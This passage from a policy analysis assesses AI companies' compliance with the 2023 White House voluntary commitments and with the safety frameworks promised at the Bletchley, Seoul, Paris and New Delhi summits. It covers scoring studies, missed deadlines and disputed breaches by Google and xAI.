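The average was about 53%. Companies did badly on protecting model weights, for which the paper gives two averages, 17% and 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has a zero in the text and full marks in the detailed grid. The 17% figure is the better one to use, because it fits the paper's list of 11 companies that scored zero. (The same discrepancy explains Palantir's two overall scores. The group averages below rely on the higher one, but the lower one would change them by only about a percentage point.)

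A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Those reasons apply less to rewards for outsiders who find flaws, since a company that wants reports has to tell people about the reward. The average score for these rewards was still only 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero.

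Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, and only they showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House's list. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### Why the first signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the July signatories were the six Forum members and Inflection.

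Inflection is the only company that can help separate the effect of being in the first cohort from that of belonging to the Forum. It appeared with the president and the rest of the first cohort in July 2023 but was not a Forum member, and its score of 36.7% was below the September group's average. Being in the first cohort was evidently not enough to produce a high score. But Inflection was atypical by the time of the study, because Microsoft had hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

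The Forum itself may have helped its members. Wang and colleagues note that it has published technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. But Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, seven months before the cutoff for evidence, so the Forum had little time to change their practices.

Part of the gap could also be circular, because some indicators give credit for engagement itself, so companies chosen for it score higher. Forum membership counted as evidence both that a company shared information with other companies and that it belonged to a body that shares information on risks. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their point for sharing information with the government through testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

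This can explain only a small part of the gap. Forum members averaged 22.3 of the 30 points, and the others averaged 12.2. If three indicators of this kind had gone to every Forum member and to nobody else, removing them would leave members with 19.3 points out of 27, or 72%, and the others with 12.2, or 45%. The gap would narrow from 34 percentage points to 26. The actual indicators were less one-sided than that. IBM, Salesforce and Scale AI, for example, also got credit for sharing information with other companies. Removing all four information-sharing indicators from the published grid leaves members at 73% and the others at 42%.

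The scoring also understates the gap between Forum members and the others, because companies that make no audio or image models got the watermarking points automatically. On that commitment, 14 of the 16 companies had full marks. Without the four watermarking indicators, Forum members would average 71% and the others 33%. Company size doesn't explain the gap either. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have plenty of staff to write safety documents, but so does Apple, which came last.

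The gap is therefore real, at least in what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues doubt that the first cohort's two extra months explain it, because both cohorts had more than 15 months before the cutoff. They hypothesize that the first cohort's business practices fit the commitments better. That would be a selection effect, but the opposite of the adverse selection in Responsible Care, where dirtier firms were more likely to belong.

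The way the commitments were drafted supports this hypothesis. The White House asked the four companies at the May meeting for ideas, and those four also have the highest scores. They average 78%, while Amazon, Meta and Inflection average 57%. A company that helps draft a list of promises is likely to include things it already does or can easily do, and would then score well without changing anything. It is also possible that the White House, looking for the most advanced companies, happened to choose the most careful ones.

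The study can't show an incentive effect because it measured the companies only once, with no baseline from before July 2023, and had no comparison group, since all 16 companies signed. A score for xAI or Mistral at the same date would have helped a little, though companies that don't sign such commitments probably differ in other ways too. The weak evidence for an incentive effect concerns openness more than safety. FedScoop noted that Google and Salesforce had published updates on their progress, and Anthropic keeps a web page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done. The companies might not have published these if they hadn't made public commitments.

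### Disclosure and conduct

A high score can also hide poor practice. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but the Washington Post reported that it rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. A whistleblower said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The study could not account for this because it excluded press reports and its indicators measured whether a company tests, not for how long. Cutting tests short to meet a launch date is very close to racing, and the company that reportedly did so ranked first in the study.

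Transformer also reported, a year after the first announcement, that OpenAI's rewards for finding flaws did not cover problems with its models. The study gave OpenAI full marks on that commitment too, possibly because OpenAI had widened its programme before the end of 2024 or because the scorers were more generous. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who follows the labs' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Microsoft and Meta, for example, did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the White House's text specifically mentions this. Meta replied that it tested for related hacking abilities.

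The commitments are also weak evidence for entrenchment. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, complained to NPR in July 2023 that established firms could "game" the arrangement while newcomers had no say. That was a fair description of the drafting, but eight more companies joined within two months, and signing did not oblige them to buy anything or pass an audit. Such a promise is unlikely to raise rivals' costs by much. It could have hurt them indirectly if it had become the model for a law, or if buyers had taken a signature as proof of quality, but the study provides no evidence on either possibility.

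Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- They should be precise about both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.
- They should fit the company, or at least its place in the supply chain. Asking for better security around model weights makes little sense for a firm that mostly uses other people's models.
- They should let the public check. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing on what they had done for each commitment, and on what they would not have done otherwise.

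The last recommendation would best distinguish the effects of selection from those of incentives, although companies have an interest in claiming that their promises led to work they had already planned. The White House moved some way in this direction in 2024, when it obtained separate commitments on sexual images made without consent. Those gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms.

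### After January 2025

The companies had said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues. In November 2024, Donald Trump was elected after promising to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with the government or building AI responsibly. Anthropic and Microsoft, two of the four highest scorers, declined to comment.

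Trump repealed the order in January 2025. Wang and colleagues point out that he did not cancel the commitments. But the administration that had obtained them was gone, and it had never set up a way to monitor them, so companies could quietly drop their promises without the government necessarily noticing.

The US government later turned to agreements with individual companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). xAI was included even though it was not on the 2023 list.

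## The Bletchley and Seoul summits and their safety commitments

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Beforehand it asked seven companies to publish their safety policies, the same seven that had appeared with President Biden in July when the White House announced its first voluntary commitments. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to make a more easily checked promise, that each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025.

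### The guests at Bletchley

The UK Government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries besides Britain: 40 industry bodies, 27 governments, 46 academic and civil society bodies, and seven multilateral organisations such as the UN. Half of the industry bodies were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

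Every large Western developer came to Bletchley, including Mistral, Cohere and Musk's xAI, then a few months old. So did chip designers, Palantir and the German defence company Helsing, so attending doesn't show that a company was unusually careful. China sent officials, and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, also came. Neither later signed the Seoul commitments, though three Chinese companies that had not been at Bletchley did.

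Two days before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that it had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, helped organise the letter. The summit's participant list had more academic and civil society bodies than companies, but about half of those bodies were universities and learned academies. One of the bodies, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, builds language models itself and signed the Seoul commitments as a company. The list includes groups that study harm to the public, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade union. So the complaint was fair about workers but less fair about civil society as a whole.

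Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped plan the Bletchley summit, said it was limited to about 100 people because Bletchley Park is a small venue and he wanted a tight focus (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, 2023). In the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials described the guests as people and organisations "who have already done thinking in this area" and promised others a chance to contribute beforehand. Velasco and colleagues also defend small meetings, arguing that a very large group can lose focus and struggle to agree on anything. The drawback of Clifford's approach is that choosing guests by prior expertise favours the companies building the technology, because they have usually done the most thinking about it.

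The small format did produce an agreement. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI accepted a plan for governments to test their next models before and after release, according to Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. Ten countries and the European Union joined them, but China did not. The companies' commitment was weak. The government told UK Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that they would support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models. By late April 2024, three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute the pre-release access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The companies were still welcome at the Seoul summit a month later.

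### The request for safety policies

Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, asked the seven companies in September 2023 to describe their policies in nine areas. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK Government, 2023) lists these areas, which include testing, the security of model weights, misuse, the vetting of training data, and "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what to do as models become more dangerous. The government said it was concentrating on the frontier developers with the highest risks, so it chose companies by how dangerous their models might become, not by how well they handled the danger.

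Six companies published their answers on 27 October, five days before the summit, and Inflection also replied. This is the clearest case of a host linking a summit to disclosure, but the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* mentions no condition for attending, and more than 30 other industry bodies came to Bletchley without having to publish anything.

On the same day, the government published 42 practices it thought frontier developers should follow. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues (2023) used them to score the six policies. Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for a practice it clearly met, one for one it might have met and none for one it failed to meet. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic got 82% of the 84 possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

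The scores partly measure how well each company answered the questions. Amazon's reply was short, for instance, and Anthropic lost points because it seems to have misread a question about training data as one about its users' data. Meta lost many of its points on security and misuse, where letting anyone download its models counted against it. The researchers called their work a rapid review and published the spreadsheet so readers could change the scores.

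The request produced a set of public answers to the same nine questions, which made the companies easier to compare. At least one company's answers were private at first. Anthropic had sent them to the government in a letter of 5 October, as it explains in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. Without the summit, outsiders might never have seen the letter.

The request achieved less on capability scaling, the area the government put first. Only Anthropic had published a policy, in September, the month of Donelan's request. The approaching summit may have influenced the timing, but the policy was not a reply to the request. Google DeepMind wrote that it was still preparing its policy, OpenAI's was also unfinished, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. OpenAI published its framework that December and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, so the request may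 have sped up work already under way.

The Bletchley summit also did little to change the order of the companies. The same four led in the later study of the White House commitments, with Amazon and Meta again behind them. The two studies use different criteria, and both look mainly at what companies disclose. But the gap between the leaders and the other two evidently existed before Bletchley, so the summit cannot have caused it.

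Some critics thought good answers to all nine questions would still leave important problems unaddressed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, called most of the requests "fine asks" in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), but argued that no company's own policy could address some priorities.

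### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42 (a technology group from Abu Dhabi), IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver (which runs South Korea's main search engine), OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. All but G42 and Zhipu had attended the Bletchley summit. Four more companies joined in February 2025, days before the deadline: Nvidia, Magic (an American coding startup), and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex (2025)).

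The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the eight White House promises almost item by item and then adds the new one. In its framework, each company would do four things:

- explain how it assesses the risks of a model, including before release
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it
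- describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below those thresholds
- say what it will do if a model reaches one

Suppose a lab sets its threshold at the ability to guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus. It tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it, the lab must add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable, and if no safeguard is good enough, it must not develop or release the model. The White House commitments had no such rule.

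The companies kept considerable freedom, however. Each sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate". It can change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and it can withhold commercially sensitive details. The commitments also apply only to frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that has fallen behind could argue that none of its models qualify, although it would still have promised to publish a framework. As with the White House commitments, the hosts appointed nobody to check compliance. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, companies' self-reporting is the only form of accountability for promises of this kind.

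### Who published a framework

The deadline was the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. Just afterwards, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories. Six had met every part of the promise, four had met some of it and six fell short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The best grade was Anthropic's B-, and the Midas Project named Meta and xAI among the companies that had missed some part of the promise, according to its press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

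The table shows where all 20 signatories stood at the end of 2025, based largely on METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models and helped to popularise safety frameworks.

| Framework | Signed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | |
| Published after the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (at first only a draft) | Magic, Nvidia |
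| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

IBM summarised its existing rules for managing AI, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document meets the commitments the companies made in Seoul.

Twelve of the 20 companies have therefore published a framework, and few of those that missed the deadline have published one since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in both its March and December 2025 editions, and the December count is the most recent full one. A version of Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that mentions events of February 2026 still lists the same six companies as having published nothing. The companies that do publish have kept revising their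 frameworks. Anthropic released version 3.3 in May 2026 and has since replaced it with version 3.4, as METR's *Published company policies* shows.

None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that most of the companies that failed to publish one are not Chinese. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum predicts publication better than nationality does. All six Forum members published, compared with six of the 14 other signatories. The companies that didn't publish probably had different reasons. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed, and IBM and Samsung could say that they don't build frontier models. Mistral and Zhipu have neither excuse, since their business is to compete with the leading labs.

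The summit probably prompted some of these frameworks, but not the three earliest, which came before the signing. Magic also published its framework, in July 2024, before it signed. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), those four companies were still the only ones with a framework that September. The number then tripled in six months. Several companies, including Meta, published in the last days before the deadline, which strongly suggests that the deadline mattered. Two prominent developers that never signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had no framework when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment.

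This is better evidence of an incentive effect than the White House commitments provide, because it includes a starting point, a deadline and a few companies outside the agreement. It isn't conclusive, because the European Union was drafting its code of practice in the same months, and large companies could see that they would soon need a framework anyway. Companies willing to sign were also probably more willing to publish. Still, the summit very likely led some companies to produce frameworks sooner, and perhaps led a few to produce frameworks they otherwise wouldn't have. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits' regular schedule, which gave companies a date to work towards.

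### Strong and weak frameworks

A company could meet the deadline with a document that committed it to very little. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

| | Anthropic | Cohere | Median of twelve |
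|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 7% | 16% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 21% | 5% | 17% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 12% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 7% | 20% |
| Overall | 34% | 8% | 18% |

Anthropic and Cohere differ most in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic describes in detail something like an executive in charge of risk. Cohere mentions a related role but barely explains it. Cohere also leaves out the danger that a model might act on its own or copy itself, on the grounds that research into such abilities is immature. Most other companies give no reason for their omissions. But a framework that omits a danger has no threshold for it, so it never requires the company to hold back a model because of that danger.

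Good and bad features often appear in the same document. Meta's document is among the most concrete about what could go wrong. For example, it describes a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help, which testers can look for. Yet Meta promises to secure a dangerous model only as far as is "commercially practicable", which leaves it free to decide that security costs too much.

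Even the best frameworks are weak on the central promise. The Seoul text says that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. However, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the standard explains only part of the shortfall.

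Like the scores for the White House commitments, SaferAI's scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Other graders have put Google DeepMind well above Meta, but SaferAI put it one point below, largely because Google DeepMind's wording leaves more to the company's own discretion.

Newer versions of the frameworks have not solved the problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI now have fuller frameworks. It also found that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because some still lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

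### What a breach cost

The commitments carry no penalty, so a company that breaks them risks only its reputation and its standing with the hosts. Google's case shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental. About three weeks later, it published a model card, the document in which a lab reports a model's test results and limits. The first version of the card was short, and a more detailed one followed at the end of April.

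In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories objected to Google's delay in publishing safety information and to how little it had disclosed about outside testing. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the governments and other outside testers involved. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

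Both sides could find support in the text. Signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they do so, but the text sets no date for publishing the results and doesn't define deployment. Google could therefore have tested the model properly, reported late and still technically kept its promise. The parliamentarians had a stronger point about outside testers, because signatories also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and others are involved in assessing their models, though that wording lets a company say very little. Nobody had the job of ruling on the dispute, and it was left unresolved.

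The case against xAI is simpler. By the February 2025 deadline, it had published only a draft, which covered future models and in which it promised a revised version within three months. It missed that second deadline in May, as the Midas Project pointed out, and published the final framework in August. In July, it had released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. The draft had contained specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework no longer contained them.

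The main purpose of a safety framework is to set limits before there is a product to sell. A company defeats that purpose if it removes a threshold its own model has already passed. The Seoul commitments allow changes, but only with a public explanation. xAI may have had a good reason for the change, such as a flawed test, but outsiders could not easily tell whether it was fixing a mistake or weakening its commitment.

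Neither episode led to the company's removal from the list of signatories. Officials have changed the list only once since 2024, to add names in February 2025, according to the log in the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). As of June 2026, the companies that never published a framework were still on it. The hosts in Paris did not make an issue of the deadline either. The newsletter Transformer complained in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that the summit was supposed to build on the Seoul promises but "ignored them entirely".

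Later invitations follow the same pattern. Mistral, which had published nothing, and Cohere, which had the lowest score, both had seats at the G7 lunch in Évian in June 2026, as did Google DeepMind's chief executive. Google DeepMind and xAI had signed new testing agreements with the US government the month before. Some signatories are missing from other lists, such as the industry reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but they aren't consistently the ones that broke their commitments. That list includes Cohere but not Amazon, which published on time. There is no public sign that any host has dropped a company for breaking its commitments.

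Jimmy Pham of the Midas Project warned in 2025 that companies might be "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises while failing to follow through". Events since then support his warning, at least for the companies that published nothing. Google and xAI did get bad publicity, but partly because they had published enough for critics to hold against them. Critics can't fault a company for deleting thresholds if it never published a framework.

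Legislators have since introduced penalties for breaking some of these promises. California's SB-53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The fines also give these companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation, and the vaguer a framework is, the harder a violation will be to prove.

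## The Paris and New Delhi summits

France and India co-hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due on the opening day, but the hosts were more interested in investment. In New Delhi a year later, India did ask AI companies to promise to publish data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. Neither promise would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

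### Paris

In his main speech, President Macron described AI as a force for progress and said that France would invest massively in it. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that he was presenting France as Europe's leader in AI. In the summit's joint declaration, governments and international bodies committed to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They agreed that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Paris AI Summit* (2025), so safety was one aim among seven. Labs were not parties to the declaration and did not have to promise anything in it.

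About 60 countries signed the declaration, including China, India and Japan, but the United States and Britain refused for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Britain had started the summits to deal with dangerous AI, and a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the "harder questions around national security", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, thought the refusal could damage Britain's credibility in shaping AI standards.

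Many people called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, but for different reasons. Anthropic's Dario Amodei used the phrase because he wanted more urgency about a fast-moving technology. The Future of Life Institute went further and urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered extremely vague. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also used the phrase in the subtitle of *The Paris AI Summit*, although they welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats. A participant quoted in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* thought the summit had missed a chance to address the global inequalities that AI is making worse.

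Anthropic kept its place despite Amodei's criticism. He was on stage in New Delhi the next year and at Macron's G7 lunch in Évian a few months later.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics and IT minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. There are two of them, although Vaishnaw listed four on stage, the last two being variations on the second, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). Both are voluntary:

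- **Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage.** Companies will publish statistics based on anonymised and aggregated data about how people use their systems. Governments are meant to use these to plan for changes in jobs, skills and the economy. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework*, adds that companies can publish directly or through international collaborations.
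- **Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations.** Companies will work with governments and local groups to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing AI in languages and cultures that current tests neglect.

The Asia Group, a consultancy, says in its business briefing *The Big Picture* (2026) that the usage statistics are due by the next summit. It expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a G7 scheme in which developers describe their own practices.

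*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the commitments a retreat from the risk thresholds promised in Seoul. The first commitment, to publish usage statistics, can't help a host tell a lab that rushes its safety tests from one that takes its time, because both can publish them equally easily. The second is closer to safety. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) says that it extends safety testing to other languages, where a model might answer a dangerous request that it refuses in English. But companies have not promised to act on any problems they find.

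The Seoul commitments still stood, but Perrigo (2026) observed in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the new text did not explicitly mention them or any other earlier attempt to deal with AI risks.

The governments' own declaration was equally mild. Unlike the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, it left out frontier AI. During the negotiations, a proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, became a "Trusted AI Commons". DGA Group suspects that outside pressure softened parts of the text. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, and by March the Indian government counted 91 countries and international organisations as endorsers, according to New India Samachar (2026). Despite the American endorsement, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

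The lab executives expressed more worry than appeared in the documents. OpenAI's Sam Altman said early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and suggested an international body for AI like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan (*India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026) that people had discussed risks such as loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but none of this reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, was more forgiving and called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

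### Who signed

The Asia Group names eleven signatories, seven of them North American (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). There may be a twelfth, because Vaishnaw called twelve leaders to the stage by their first names, though one company could have sent two people.

The seven North American companies had all signed in Seoul, and six of them are the only members of the Frontier Model Forum. The other 13 Seoul signatories are not on the list, though some were in New Delhi on other business. Mistral's Arthur Mensch gave a keynote at the summit on the danger of depending on AI from foreign suppliers who could switch it off, and G42 announced a supercomputer in India with several partners. It is unclear whether Mistral refused to sign or was not asked.

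The same is true of xAI. It had signed in Seoul, so it evidently had no objection in principle to voluntary commitments, but it is not on the New Delhi list, and Musk was not among the twelve people called to the stage.

No Chinese lab appears on the list either, probably because of timing and politics. The summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, and China sent a smaller delegation than it had to Paris. India and China are also strategic rivals, and during the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains. A Chinese company had little to gain from appearing with Prime Minister Narendra Modi that week. China still took part in the summit, sending a vice minister and endorsing the declaration. Chinese labs may not object to such commitments in general. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies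 before that summit, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that the low number who signed did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

The New Delhi commitments do not include any Chinese labs. DGA Group points out that Chinese labs dominate open models, which anyone can download and adapt cheaply, and that these models appeal to many poorer countries. Usage statistics from American labs will therefore leave out much of the AI use that the commitments are supposed to measure.

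### Investment and deals

Indian officials said the summit produced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. Nolan reports that Vaishnaw gave a different figure, over $200 billion in AI and related technology within two years. Most of either total comes from two Indian conglomerates that are not on the list of signatories. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035, so only a fraction of that money is likely to arrive within two years.

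Much of the American money had been promised before. Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50 billion in poorer countries by 2030, a figure that The Asia Group describes as existing commitments, and Google repeated an earlier promise to build a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam. According to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, Amazon plans to spend $35 billion on its business in India by 2030. Google also announced two new $30 million funds, one for AI in government and one for AI in science.

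The deals that individual labs made say more about what they wanted from the week.

| Signatory | Announced or launched around the summit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | First customer of a data centre run by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), starting at 100 megawatts; ChatGPT for staff across Tata companies; training for 100,000 students and developers |
| Anthropic | First Indian office, in Bengaluru; partnership with the IT company Infosys; tests of its models with three Indian organisations |
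| Google | Undersea cable project between the US and India; climate technology centre with the Indian government |
| Microsoft | Training in AI for 20 million Indian workers by 2028 |
| Cohere | Open models that cover more than 70 languages |
| Sarvam AI | Two language models, the larger one covering 22 Indian languages |
| Gnani AI | Speech recognition model |

Several of these fit the second commitment closely. Cohere and Sarvam already market their AI on its command of many languages, and Anthropic's tests with Indian organisations are meant to be relevant to local needs. These companies promised something they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The work can still be useful, but the summit doesn't deserve credit for all of it. The White House commitments of 2023 have the same problem.

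Sharing a platform did not make the labs less competitive. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports an awkward moment, which spread quickly online, when Altman and Amodei would not hold hands on stage. That is weak evidence of rivalry. The deals are better evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic each partnered with one of India's two best-known IT companies, TCS and Infosys, which compete for the same clients. The labs were competing for customers, though, and nothing suggests that either cut its safety work to win them.

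### Did the hosts trade safety for investment?

Critics of the later summits suspect that the hosts stopped asking about safety to avoid scaring off investors. This fits the order of events, since the earlier hosts, Britain and South Korea, asked for safety policies and thresholds, while France and India did not and used their summits to advertise themselves as places to build AI. Perrigo thought the Paris and New Delhi summits were as much trade fairs as diplomatic meetings, and some policymakers in New Delhi told Nolan much the same.

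It is much harder to show that investment was the reason. Most of the money came from Indian conglomerates that a promise about frontier models would hardly have affected, and the largest American pledges came before the summit. The Indian government was also probably not afraid of upsetting investors. On 10 February, less than a week before the summit, it announced that platforms would have to take down deepfakes within three hours, a rule that DGA Group describes as one of the world's strictest of its kind.

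American policy may explain at least as much. Most of the leading labs are American, and their government had made clear in Paris that it opposed anything like international regulation. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, and to a lesser extent in China, that other countries have little leverage. A host with little leverage might well ask for something the labs would happily give, whether or not it got a data centre in return.

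A kinder view, which has some merit, is that the earlier summits were too narrow and India included poorer countries and smaller developers that had been left out. Four Indian companies signed commitments in New Delhi, whereas none had signed those made in Seoul. Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere also started a network on trustworthy AI. Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026), which is otherwise critical, says that the commitment on languages addresses a concrete problem. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked the summit's slogan about welfare and happiness for all and doubted that any Western host would have dared to use it.

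All the smaller developers that signed came from the host country except Cohere, which had also been at the earlier summits. No African, Latin American or Southeast Asian company is on the list. This looks more like a host promoting its own companies, as France would do again with Mistral at Évian, than a new place for small developers in general. The commitments also leave out questions that many people in poorer countries were asking. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, was still waiting for a discussion of lost jobs, electricity and the effect on artists. Open Future objects that the first commitment covers measuring AI's effects after companies have deployed it, which skips the question of where it should be used at all. Amnesty International wanted binding limits on uses such as mass surveillance but got none.

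The hosts could have broadened participation without dropping safety. India could have asked for tests in Hindi or Tamil and also asked the Seoul signatories for their overdue frameworks, without excluding anyone. The clearest effect of the change was therefore that the large labs had to do less to get a place on stage, whether or not anyone intended this.

### Plans for Geneva

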